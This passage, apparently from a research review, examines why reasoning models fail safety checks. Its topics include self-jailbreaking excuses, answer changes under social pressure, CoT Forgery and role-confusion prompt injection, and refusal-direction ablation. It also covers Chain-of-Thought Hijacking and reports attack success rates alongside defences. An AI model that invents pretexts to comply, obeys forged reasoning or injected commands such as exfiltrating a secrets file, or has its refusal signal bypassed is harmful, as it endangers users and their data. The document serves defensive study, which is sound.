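| Logical fallacies | It gets tangled in complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt | 2–5% |

In the meeting example, a plausible purpose makes a request look acceptable. Benign reframing is the only type that closely matches this weakness. In the most common type, the model correctly identifies the request as risky but wrongly concludes that it should answer, so a better sense of which purposes are plausible would not help.

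A language model assigned the types, and two human experts checked a sample of 200. The experts' labels correlated with the model's at 0.83 and 0.85. Correlation is an odd measure for categories with no natural order, but most disagreements were between benign reframing and logical fallacies, so the large reported share of warnings is probably accurate. It is less certain that the models came up with their excuses on their own, because WildJailbreak includes prompts written to trick models, and some may have suggested the excuse.

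Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, avoid this problem by using 313 plainly harmful requests with no trickery. They studied open models that other developers had trained to reason about mathematics, science or code, and compared them with the same models before that training. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning models did so between 60% and 95% of the time. In 20% to 60% of the reasoning models' failures, the chain of thought contained a self-jailbreaking sentence. For instance, when one model was asked for a way to steal customers' card details from a shop, its chain of thought included the suggestion that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nobody had said so.

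The models could still recognize harmful requests, labelling 95% to 99% of the same requests unsafe when asked only to classify them. Yong and Bach also searched the training data of one model, s1.1, for the justifications it usually gave, such as assuming that a request was hypothetical or educational, and found none. The model had apparently learned a general habit of finding a way to complete the task, which is useful in mathematics.

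It is harder to tell whether the excuse causes the harmful answer or merely accompanies it. Mao and colleagues tried the 2,000 prompts on three Qwen3 models with thinking on and off:

| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

Thinking made all three models less safe, but switching it off reduced unsafe answers by a net of only about a quarter for the largest model and less than a tenth for the 14B model. If self-jailbreak had caused nearly 80% of the unsafe answers, switching thinking off should have prevented most of them. In many cases, the model would probably have complied anyway, and it wrote an excuse only because it had to write something before answering.

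Yong and Bach found signs that the excuses at least partly cause the model to comply. They measured how strongly the internal activity of s1.1-7B represented a request as harmful, and this fell as the model produced its excuses. When they artificially strengthened the representation right after an excuse, the model started refusing again.

Deliberate attacks on this reasoning can be much more effective than the justifications for complying that models generate on their own. *H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that cut refusal rates from 98% to below 2%.

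### Repairing the reasoning

If a model's reasoning usually goes wrong only after it has identified the risk, developers may be able to correct the later steps and leave the rest alone. Mao and colleagues based a training method, Chain-of-Guardrails, on this idea. The model first answers a harmful request as usual. A classifier then checks the reasoning for self-jailbreak and identifies its type, which determines the correction.

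The method has two versions. Safety Recomposition keeps the part of the reasoning that identifies the risk and rewrites the analysis and decision that followed. Safety Backtrack keeps the whole reasoning chain, including its mistakes, and adds a passage that checks and corrects it. During training, the flawed part serves as context, and the model learns only from the self-check and the final answer.

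The researchers collected 15,000 harmful requests to produce the training examples, then tested the trained models on five safety benchmarks and four benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding. The results for Qwen3-32B are below, alongside those of two earlier methods, STAR-1 and SafeKey.

| Training | Average attack success | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 85.8 |
| STAR-1 | 14.9% | 77.0 |
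| SafeKey | 9.6% | 75.0 |
| Safety Backtrack | 9.9% | 83.6 |
| Safety Recomposition | 6.1% | 84.9 |

SafeKey made the model about as safe as Safety Backtrack did, but it reduced reasoning ability by nearly 11 points, while Safety Backtrack reduced it by about two. Safety Recomposition did better than both on average safety and average reasoning ability. Its weakest result was on harmful prompts that an automated attacker had reworded, where it reduced attack success from 80% to 17%. SafeKey reduced it to 10%.

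A test in Safety Backtrack suggests that models easily learn excuses. When Qwen3-8B learned from the flawed reasoning as well as the correction, attack success on the reworded prompts rose from 27% to 60%, even though a rebuttal followed each bad argument in the training data.

Yong and Bach restored refusals with much less data. Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training of s1.1-7B raised its refusal rate above 95% on safety benchmarks and preserved its reasoning performance. The two studies are good evidence that developers can fix this fault without giving up reasoning. They don't show that the repaired models would withstand an attacker who studies them, because the attacks came from existing collections. Mao and colleagues' safety benchmarks also contain only harmful requests, so a model that had simply become quicker to refuse would score well on them.

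### Pressure to reconsider

A model can also change its answer because someone keeps pressing it to. Li and colleagues measured this in the nine reasoning models mentioned earlier, using 700 multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to law. Whenever a model answered correctly, they sent it eight follow-up messages in random order. Some asked whether it was sure, while others proposed a wrong answer or claimed that most people disagreed.

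The study counts changed answers to quiz questions, not refusals, and none of the messages was meant to elicit harmful output. It is relevant to safety checks because most of the messages contained no evidence, so a model that had reached the right answer by reasoning had no good reason to abandon it.

Seven of the nine models gave the right answer in 95% to 99% of the follow-up rounds, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and Claude 4.5 scored 86%. On a score that penalises early mistakes more heavily, eight of the nine did significantly better than GPT-4o, but the differences were modest (0.12 to 0.40 standard deviations). GPT-4o was the only model without reasoning and differed from the others in many ways, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from reasoning. Comparing the same models with thinking switched on and off would have been more informative.

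Li and colleagues sorted the failures into five modes and attributed half of them to self-doubt and social conformity. The follow-up message largely determined the mode, so this breakdown is weak evidence of how the models think. For instance, if a model changed its answer after being asked "are you sure?", the researchers counted the failure as self-doubt.

| Failure mode | Messages that define it | Failures | Failures per message type |
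|---|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | Two: simple questioning, plain disagreement | 338 | 169 |
| Social conformity | Three: claimed expertise, majority opinion, false agreement | 337 | 112 |
| Suggestion hijacking | One: a proposed wrong answer | 155 | 155 |
| Emotional susceptibility | Two: disappointment, rudeness | 278 | 139 |
| Reasoning fatigue | None: the answer keeps switching back and forth | 239 | – |

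Self-doubt and social conformity cover five of the eight messages, so they would account for 62.5% of failures if all eight were equally effective. They account for 61%, leaving out fatigue, which has no message of its own. Their large share is therefore weak evidence about the models. Per message type, social pressure was the least effective approach and simple questioning the most effective. Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 produced more than half of all failures, so the totals mostly reflect the weaknesses of those two models.

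The success of simple questioning is the most relevant result for safety checks. Those messages only prompted the models to reconsider questions they had already answered correctly, without offering an argument or an alternative answer. The models often recovered, and the most common pattern was at least two rounds of wrong answers followed by a return to the right one. That delay matters more for an agent than in a quiz, because the agent may act on a wrong answer, for example by sending an email, before it corrects itself.

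### The case for weighing context

Models still have reason to weigh requests. One test of needless refusals includes a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. A model that considers what the user is trying to do will help, instead of reacting to the word "kill" and refusing. As noted earlier, o1 was safer than GPT-4o without refusing more harmless requests.

Developers rely on this kind of judgment because they can't write a rule for every case. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly gives Claude factors to weigh in reaching "holistic judgments", so that it can act well in situations that rules might not anticipate. It also lists some things Claude should never do, whatever the arguments.

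Weighing context can also expose disguised harm. For example, more reasoning helped gpt-oss-120b with requests whose harmful meaning was spread over a long input. These requests came from the user, so a model that checked only who sent them would have missed the danger.

The reply is convincing for users' own requests, where the purpose often decides whether the model should help, but it is much weaker for injected text. An assistant that passes on the notice about the double booking without changing the calendar has not refused anything the user asked for, so further weighing would not prevent a needless refusal. The assistant can still judge whether the notice is worth mentioning or looks suspicious enough to warn the user about. A mistake in that judgment would waste a little of the user's attention but would not move the meeting.

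## Injected text that imitates the model's own reasoning

A pretext has to persuade the model, so a weak one may fail. An attacker can avoid this risk by making injected text look like reasoning the model has already finished. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) calls this attack CoT (chain of thought) Forgery. It succeeded in about 60% of attempts against six OpenAI models that resisted nearly all ordinary jailbreaks.

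### How a model tells who is speaking

A language model receives a conversation as one continuous run of tokens, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any web pages the model has fetched, and its own earlier reasoning. Software inserts role tags to mark where each part begins and ends and where it came from. The tag also sets how much authority the text should have. A model should follow requests under the user tag, treat text under the tool tag as information, and act on the conclusions under the thinking tag.

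Users and web pages can't normally produce these tags, because the tags are reserved tokens and the software splits typed copies into ordinary tokens. A model could therefore identify every source correctly by finding the most recent real tag and ignoring everything else. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a network with only two layers could do this.

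Models don't reliably learn this rule, probably because tags and style nearly always match in training. Requests appear under the user tag, data under the tool tag, and rough working notes under the thinking tag. A model that identifies roles by style will therefore almost always be right, but it will make mistakes when someone writes in the style of another role. Ye and colleagues call this error role confusion. The model gives text the authority of the role it sounds like, whatever its tag.

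The thinking role is especially useful for an attacker to imitate because a model reasons so that it can use the conclusions later, and the reasoning would be pointless if it had to establish each conclusion again. In the notation used earlier, the model draws its verdict from $P(y \mid x, r)$, where $r$ is its own reasoning. Forged reasoning arrives as part of the input $x$. If the model treats it as part of $r$, the attacker can supply a conclusion directly instead of steering the model towards it.

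OpenAI's safety training may have made its models easier to imitate. In their write-up of the research, Ye and colleagues describe the reasoning of OpenAI's models at the time as terse and full of safety considerations. They think deliberative alignment probably produced this style.

### Two tests of forged reasoning

The first test used StrongREJECT, a collection of 313 harmful requests. The researchers sent each request with forged reasoning in a single user message. They had no access to the closed models' weights and did not revise failed attempts.

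In the second test, an agent had to summarise one of 100 Wikipedia pages on a computer that also held a file of secrets. Each page contained a hidden command to send the file to an outside server. Each page had two versions, one with only the command and one that added forged reasoning in favour of obeying it. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent tried to send the file.

| Test | Models | Success without forged reasoning | Success with it |
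|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini | 0–4% | over 80% |
| Harmful requests | GPT-5 nano, mini and full | 0–4% | 17–52% |
| Agent data leak | gpt-oss-20b | 26% | 56–70% |
| Agent data leak | the other models | 0–2% | 56–70% |

The attack also worked on three models from other companies, with success rates of 92% for GLM-4.6, 84% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% for MiniMax-M2.

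The baselines are imperfect. For harmful requests, the researchers ran the plain requests themselves but took the figures for standard jailbreaks from OpenAI's published model cards. In the agent test, the forged text included a justification that the bare command lacked, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sounding like the model from the effect of giving a reason. All the models ran at maximum reasoning effort, so the results don't show whether less reasoning would have made them safer or more vulnerable.

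### Changing the reason and changing the style

Two further experiments on the harmful requests separate the effect of the argument from that of its style. In the first, Ye and colleagues replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as making permission depend on the user's clothes or the time of night. The absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the plausible ones. A model that was assessing the argument should have rejected far more of the absurd versions. With pretexts in web pages, by contrast, fitting the pretext to the user's task made it more effective.

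In the second experiment, a language model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose, with instructions to preserve its content but drop the wording and sentence structure typical of the target model's reasoning. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, with a sharp drop in every model.

Ye and colleagues also removed stylistic features one at a time for gpt-oss-20b. Normalising the sentence structure reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 26%, and replacing a common two-word phrase reduced it to 42%. Changing the pronouns made little difference (58%). The 61% starting figure is puzzling because they report over 80% for the same model elsewhere. The order of the effects is therefore more reliable than their exact size.

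The two experiments are good evidence that these models responded to how the text sounded and hardly at all to the quality of its argument. The cause is less clear, because rewriting a passage changes many things at once. The plainer version might have failed for reasons unrelated to whether it resembled the model's own reasoning.

### Measuring the perceived role

To find out which role a model assigns to a piece of text, Ye and colleagues looked at its internal activity. They took 250 passages of web text and placed each one under every role tag in turn. The words stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the activity had to come from the tags. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the tag. If $h_t$ is the model's internal state at token $t$, the probe gives each role $r$ the probability

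$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h_t + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'}}},$$

where the weights $w$ and $b$ come from training. The researchers call the probability of the thinking role "CoTness" and that of the user role "Userness".

In a conversation about growing tomatoes, the probe measured an average CoTness of 85% for gpt-oss-20b's reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation under the user tag. The probe had learned only from differences between tags, yet it responded to style when the tags were missing or wrong. This suggests that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way. In four open models, text written by users still had a Userness of 76% to 88% under the tool tag, where it should have been close to zero.

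Forged reasoning in the StrongREJECT attacks averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the plain rewrites. The forgeries probably exaggerated the features that the model associates with its own reasoning.

CoTness also predicted success before the model began its reply. The researchers ranked 626 attempts by the CoTness of the injected text, and the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. But half of the attempts were forgeries and half were plain rewrites, so this result partly repeats the finding that forgeries work better.

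A second prediction test avoids this problem. The researchers kept one data-stealing command fixed and varied the text around it in 212 ways, some of which stated that the command came from the user. In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Userness still predicted success after they controlled for the role the surrounding text claimed. Its coefficient in their regression was 6.0, so a ten-percentage-point increase in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about $e^{0.6} \approx 1.8$.

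### A predictor or a cause

Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful requests. The results went in the same direction, but Mogford doubts they show that role confusion causes the attacks to succeed. The probe may measure something that accompanies the cause rather than the cause itself. In Mogford's data, CoTness largely stopped predicting success once the style was held fixed, and about 95% of the internal difference between the forgeries and the plain rewrites lay outside the directions the probe measures.

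Changing the perceived role inside the model without changing the text could settle this. Mogford pushed the model's activations along the probe's "reasoning" direction, with little effect on behaviour. Pushing along a direction chosen specifically to control compliance also had little effect, so the method may have been too weak. Replacing the model's internal representation of a forgery with that of its plain rewrite cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size lowered it just as much.

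One of the paper's authors replied that the probe measures an effect of role perception and was never meant as a means of changing behavior. The author based the argument for causation on the test with the fixed command. Because only the surrounding text varied, the author reasoned, that text must have affected compliance through the perceived role or some part of it. The author conceded that the argument is weaker for forged reasoning, because rewriting changes so much at once.

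The argument depends on the strong assumption that the surrounding text affects compliance only through the perceived role. Some wordings might also have made the model more likely to refuse because they looked more like known attacks. Role confusion is the best explanation for these results so far, but the experiments haven't ruled out others. A defender can still rely on the narrower finding that removing the style eliminated most of the attack's effect.

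### Newer models

The models in the original tests date from 2025. In the write-up, last updated in June 2026, Ye and colleagues say leading closed models can now mostly resist CoT Forgery, but they don't name the models or give success rates.

Edelman and colleagues tested newer models on a related attack, in which text in a tool's output imitates the user instead of the model's reasoning. The injected text copied the style of a user's message and included imitation role tags made of ordinary characters. They used workspace tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tests, and compared how often each model carried out a malicious instruction from the real user with how often it carried out one from the injected text.

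| Model | Followed when the user asked | Followed when injected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

A ratio near 100% means the model treated the impostor much like the user. The refusals in the first column show that a model can reject an instruction as harmful even when it mistakes the source. On simpler tasks with harmless instructions, the impostor succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). These conditions favored the attacker, because the tools did not filter any characters from the injected text, and a real product might.

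The results also complicate the claim that a text's style decides the role a model assigns it. When Edelman and colleagues asked models where a passage had come from, imitation tags fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) finds that models' internal states still distinguish instructions from data when format cues such as quotation marks are misleading. Models may therefore have better information about a text's role than their behaviour suggests.

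### Defences

The most direct remedy is to mark the source of text more reliably. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) does this for open models by changing how software converts text to tokens, so that outsiders can't forge the reserved markers. In some models, this stopped forged conversation turns that a written warning had not. It can't be a complete defense, though, because the attacks on newer models used ordinary characters and CoT Forgery can work by style alone. Other researchers have added a role signal to every token the model reads. Edelman and colleagues note that these designs have improved resistance to injection, but their developers did not test them against imitation tags.

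Developers can also train models on imitated reasoning. Ye and colleagues suspect that newer closed models resist it this way, by learning to distrust text that doesn't quite sound like their own thinking. But they argue that a model which can't identify the true source of text must also distrust its real reasoning. It might then act against its own written conclusions, which would make the chain of thought less reliable for people who monitor it. They didn't measure this, and some self-distrust may be useful. Safety Backtrack, for example, taught models to correct their own flawed reasoning with little loss of ability.

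An experiment supports their other objection, that such training covers only the attacks it includes. Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to identify sources correctly despite misleading content, and separately despite imitation tags. Each version did very well on new attacks of the kind it had trained on. But training on imitation tags gave no protection against misleading content, and training on misleading content gave very little against imitation tags. OpenAI has automated the search for new attacks with a red-teaming model, which *GPT-Red* (2026) describes as a way to find and fix weaknesses before wider release. That should shorten the time a new attack remains useful, but the model being trained may still be learning to recognise attacks rather than sources.

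Hiding a model's reasoning denies an attacker feedback, but it would probably do little to prevent imitation. Ye and colleagues' forged reasoning worked against o4-mini and GPT-5, whose raw reasoning OpenAI already hides. Hidden reasoning sometimes appeared in visible answers, and several model families reasoned in such similar styles that one set of samples worked for most of them. An attacker also doesn't need to match the model's reasoning closely, since the forgeries scored higher on CoTness than the real reasoning did.

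A more promising approach relies on the software always having a record of where each piece of text came from. If the model treats part of a web page as the user's words, the software can detect the mismatch and raise an alarm. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent each passage. This worked until the injected text included instructions about how to answer. The check then missed nearly all the injections in one model and three-quarters in another.

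Like Ye and colleagues, they then used a probe to read the role from the model's internal activity, but they trained it on whole conversations filled with random tokens. The probe separated clean text from injections almost perfectly, including the injections that had defeated the questioning. They tested it on attacks it had not seen in training, but not against an attacker who adapts to the probe. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) got weaker results from probes closer to the original design, with detection scores between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

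Another option is to check the forged reasoning against the facts. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) defends agents by verifying what happened, without relying on the model's judgment. An earlier defence stopped all basic forgeries, but reworded ones succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on the stronger GPT models tested and 44% of the time on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Verification reduced the success rate of both kinds to zero. It is better suited to checking claims about past events, such as whether the user gave permission, than claims about what a safety policy allows.

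## How the refusal signal changes during long reasoning

Researchers have measured the internal activity of reasoning models token by token to try to find when a refusal becomes settled. Nearly all of this work uses small open models, because outsiders can't access the internals of closed ones.

### Activations and directions

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the token's activation, a list of numbers that holds what the model has computed at that point in the text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the main model in much of this work, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

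To find a direction for refusal, researchers collect activations from runs that end in refusal and from runs that end in compliance. They average each group and subtract the second average from the first. Dividing the result by its own length gives a direction $\hat r$ of length one. The projection of an activation $x$ onto this direction is

$$\hat r^{\top} x,$$

which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A high value means that the activation resembles those from refusals. To remove the direction, researchers subtract exactly that part of the activation:

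$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} x).$$

In two dimensions, if $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (2, 1)$, the projection of $x$ onto $\hat r$ is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. Removing the direction leaves $(2 - 1.2,\; 1 - 1.6) = (0.8, -0.6)$, whose projection is zero. Researchers can also add a multiple of the direction to strengthen the signal.

Both operations test whether a direction causes refusal. If it merely accompanies refusal, removing it should not change the model's behaviour. Arditi et al. found in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal in chat models that answer immediately, and that removing it disables refusal with little other damage.

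### The "caution" direction

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, looked for an equivalent in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's much larger R1. They gave it harmful requests and kept 81 clear cases of refusal or compliance. They sorted these with StrongREJECT, which rates an answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a specific and convincing harmful answer).

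A simple classifier predicted whether the model would refuse more accurately from the first 150 tokens of reasoning than from the last three tokens before the reasoning began. Refusals and non-refusals separated most clearly at layer 17. The higher accuracy is by itself weak evidence that the decision forms during reasoning, because the model may already have written in those 150 tokens that the request is illegal, and the classifier may be detecting that statement. The direction separating the two groups did align with passages about law and ethics, so the researchers named it "caution".

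Their interventions are more informative. They removed the direction on requests the model had refused and added it on requests the model had answered, first at every token and then only at the reasoning tokens.

| Intervention | Score before | Score after, all tokens | Score after, reasoning tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing caution | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Adding caution | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

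Changing the activations of the reasoning, but not those of the answer, produced most of the effect. A direction taken from the end of the prompt had little effect, raising the average score only to 0.06.

The starting score of 0.00 slightly exaggerates the first result. The researchers had picked those requests because the model refused them in a single run, and some of those refusals happened by chance. Over five fresh runs, the unmodified model averaged 0.14, which still leaves a large gap.

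An attacker who has the model's weights can also use the direction. An automated search for jailbreak prompts succeeded on 31% of requests, and on 57% when it also tried to suppress the model's caution. These prompts transferred poorly to other models, raising the success rate by 13 percentage points on a related 7B model and by 3 on a 14B model.

### What held up in four models

The 2026 revision of the paper, retitled *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, covers four models and makes more cautious claims. Yamaguchi and colleagues first tested how much the reasoning affects the answer. For each of 2,446 prompts, they sampled up to five chains of thought from a model, then five answers from each chain. If the model decides whether to refuse before it starts to reason, answers from the same chain should vary as much as answers from different chains.

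The scores varied much less when both the prompt and the reasoning chain were fixed than when only the prompt was. In the Llama model, their average standard deviation fell from 0.212 to 0.108. In gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so that model's answer was almost certain once it had written its reasoning.

The researchers then took the prompts on which reasoning had made the most difference, cut the reasoning chains off after each sentence, and let the model continue. In the Llama model, the first sentence often determined whether the model refused. An opening that described somebody else asking for something harmful usually led to a refusal, while one that treated the question as the model's own usually led to compliance. The decision formed more gradually in gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had trained with deliberative alignment. Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that a model trained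 to imitate another's reasoning learns the form of deliberation without all of its function. But the two models also differ in size, so the comparison can't show whether this explanation is right.

Removing a refusal direction made all four models more compliant. These are the average scores on 24 requests that every model had refused:

| Model | Direction taken from the reasoning | Direction taken from the end of the prompt |
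|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The direction from the reasoning worked better than the signal at the end of the prompt only in the Llama model. In the other three models, the end-of-prompt signal was at least as useful, so the 2025 result about where the decision forms does not generalise well. Removing the direction also typically lowered the models' performance on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%. Refusal in these models seems to be entangled with other abilities, and no single direction isolates it as cleanly as in older chat models.

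### Where the signal drops

Other researchers have tracked the signal along the whole chain and disagree about where it fails. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with ordinary chat models from the same families. While reading a harmful prompt, the reasoning models showed a refusal signal that partly matched the chat models' signal. The signal dropped sharply at the first token they generated. Most chains began with a word like "Okay", even when the model later refused.

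Replacing that first token with a safety-related word cut attack success from 37.4% to 4.5% on the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% on the 7B model. Starting with a longer safety phrase was not consistently better, but an eight-token phrase raised the 8B model's error rate on a test of needless refusals from 5.2% to 22.4%.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) instead found the drop at the end of the reasoning. In poorly aligned reasoning models, including two of the same DeepSeek models, the refusal score rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and collapsed in the last few tokens before the answer. They traced the collapse to a small number of attention heads, the components a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. Switching off about 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%.

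The two studies measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. Yang, Yu and colleagues took their refusal directions from the related chat models. Yin and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary answers to harmless ones, so a high score could partly reflect a harmful topic. A model reasoning about a crime might score high even if it is not going to refuse.

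The written reasoning can also support a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) shifted the Llama model's activations towards compliance. This reversed 39% of refusals when the original reasoning stayed in place and 70% when the researchers deleted it. When the model wrote new reasoning during the same intervention, 94% of refusals reversed. The new text alone kept 48% of the effect after the intervention stopped, so reasoning written under an attacker's influence continues to carry that influence.

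Switching thinking off also does more than return a model to its state before reasoning. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identifies attention heads that focus on the empty space where the reasoning would have been. Disabling them lowered refusal rates more than disabling random heads did, so the empty space apparently helps the model refuse.

### Chain-of-Thought Hijacking

If refusal depends on a signal that changes as the model reasons, an attacker might weaken that signal with entirely harmless reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested a jailbreak that gives a model a long puzzle to solve before it deals with a harmful request. On 100 requests from the HarmBench collection, the attack succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% against o4-mini, 100% against Grok 3 mini and 94% against Claude 4 Sonnet. The best of three earlier attacks on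 reasoning models succeeded 22% of the time against Claude 4 Sonnet. These rates are historical, because newer models have replaced all four and the researchers told the developers about the weakness before publishing.

To explain the result, they studied an open model, Qwen3-14B. A single direction in its activations strongly controlled its refusals. Removing this direction raised attack success from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. They then measured the refusal signal, the projection of the model's activations onto this direction, after puzzle reasoning of six lengths, from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. In the later layers, the signal for harmful requests weakened as the reasoning grew longer.

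Zhao and colleagues call this refusal dilution, and attention offers a possible mechanism. Each attention head spreads a fixed total weight of one over the tokens before the current one. If $H$ tokens state the harmful request, $L$ tokens belong to the puzzle and all receive equal weight, the request's share is

$$\frac{H}{H+L}.$$

If an attention head weighted all tokens equally, a 50-token request would get 4.8% of the weight after 1,000 puzzle tokens and 0.1% after 47,000. Real heads don't weight tokens equally, and a well-trained model could keep attending to the request however much text followed.

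The researchers therefore measured attention directly, dividing the weight on the prompt's harmful words by the weight on its puzzle words. This ratio fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, a drop of about a sixth, mostly in layers 15 to 35. The added text alone does not explain the drop, because neither set of words grows as the model reasons.

In those layers, they picked the 60 heads whose attention to the harmful words declined most consistently as the reasoning grew. Switching off all 60 nearly erased the difference in refusal signal between harmful and harmless requests. In a smaller test, switching off six of the chosen heads weakened the signal more than switching off six random ones. Heads in layers 15 to 23 mattered more than later ones.

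This is good evidence that the heads help produce the refusal signal. However, the experiment only showed a change in that signal, not that the attack succeeds because the heads attend less to the harmful words. A direct test would restore their attention to those words during a long puzzle and check whether the model starts refusing again.

### Length or change of topic

A long puzzle makes the model reason for longer and also about something other than the request. Zhao and colleagues partly separated these two changes by generating one chain of 47,000 tokens and cutting material from its middle to make shorter versions, so the topic and the final passage stayed the same. The comparison shows that longer puzzle reasoning weakens the refusal signal more than shorter puzzle reasoning does. But they had no equally long chain about the request itself, so the result can't show that long reasoning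 is harmful in general.

The attention ratio suggests that the refusal signal depends on what the model is reasoning about. A model solving a puzzle is likely to attend to the puzzle's text, which leaves a smaller share of its attention for the harmful words. Reasoning about the harmful request would presumably shift attention back to it.

Another of their experiments seems to support the idea that longer reasoning itself weakens refusal. They gave the model s1-32B harmful requests without a puzzle and varied how much it reasoned. Attacks succeeded 27% of the time when a short placeholder replaced the reasoning, 51% with reasoning of natural length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged the model to work through the problem step by step. But that encouragement could itself make the model more willing to solve the problem. Yong and Bach also found that the closely related s1.1 tends to invent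 excuses for harmful requests, so longer reasoning may weaken refusal through its content rather than its length. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, cutting the reasoning short also made the drop in the refusal signal smaller and refusals more common, but the cause is uncertain for the same reason.

The reasoning setting made no clear difference to how often the attack on GPT-5 mini succeeded. Each test used only 50 requests, and the attack succeeded on 36 (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low and 34 (68%) at high.

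A proper control would vary length and topic independently. It would follow the same harmful request with 1,000 or 20,000 tokens of reasoning about either an unrelated puzzle or the request itself. The reasoning about the request would argue neither for nor against helping. Length alone would be the cause if refusals fell equally after both kinds of long reasoning, but not if they fell only after the long puzzle. A further condition would add a reminder of the request after the long puzzle. If this restored refusal, the model would have lost track of the request but still be able to recognise harm, and developers would have a simple defence to try.

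For now, length alone looks like a poor general explanation. OpenAI found that longer thinking made its models harder to attack on many tasks, and some of the DeepSeek models' refusals depended on the first sentence, long before dilution could occur. Most plausibly, a change of topic draws attention away from the request, and additional length makes this worse.

### Training the signal to stay constant

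One response is to secure the refusal before the reasoning starts. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained models on pairs of prompts. The jailbreak pairs contain the same harmful request in plain and disguised form, and the prompt injection pairs contain the same task with and without an injection in its data.

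Activation Consistency Training (ACT) makes the model's activations on the altered prompt match those of the original model on the plain one. For each pair, it minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|\,h_{\theta}(p_{\text{altered}})[\ell,t]-h_{\text{original}}(p_{\text{plain}})[\ell,t]\,\big\|^{2},$$

where $h[\ell,t]$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The sum covers every layer but only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. There are usually about six, the markers that close the user's message and open the model's reply and reasoning. When the model begins to think, a disguised request should therefore look to it like the plain request it already refuses, and a document with an injection should look like one without.

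Shah and colleagues used about 100 pairs per model for jailbreaks and 500 for injections, plus the same number of harmless prompts to limit side effects. For comparison, they trained other copies to reproduce the original model's full reasoning and answer to the plain prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each defended model. A jailbreak counted as successful if any of up to 40 attempts at a request worked, and an injection counted as successful if any of eight attempts worked. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for the versions trained against jailbreaks.

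| Model | Jailbreak success, before and after ACT | Injection success, before and after ACT | MMLU score, before and after ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% → 1% | 100% → 37% | 83.1 → 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 0% | 96% → 59% | 80.3 → 75.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% → 14% | 100% → 63% | 60.9 → 57.4 |
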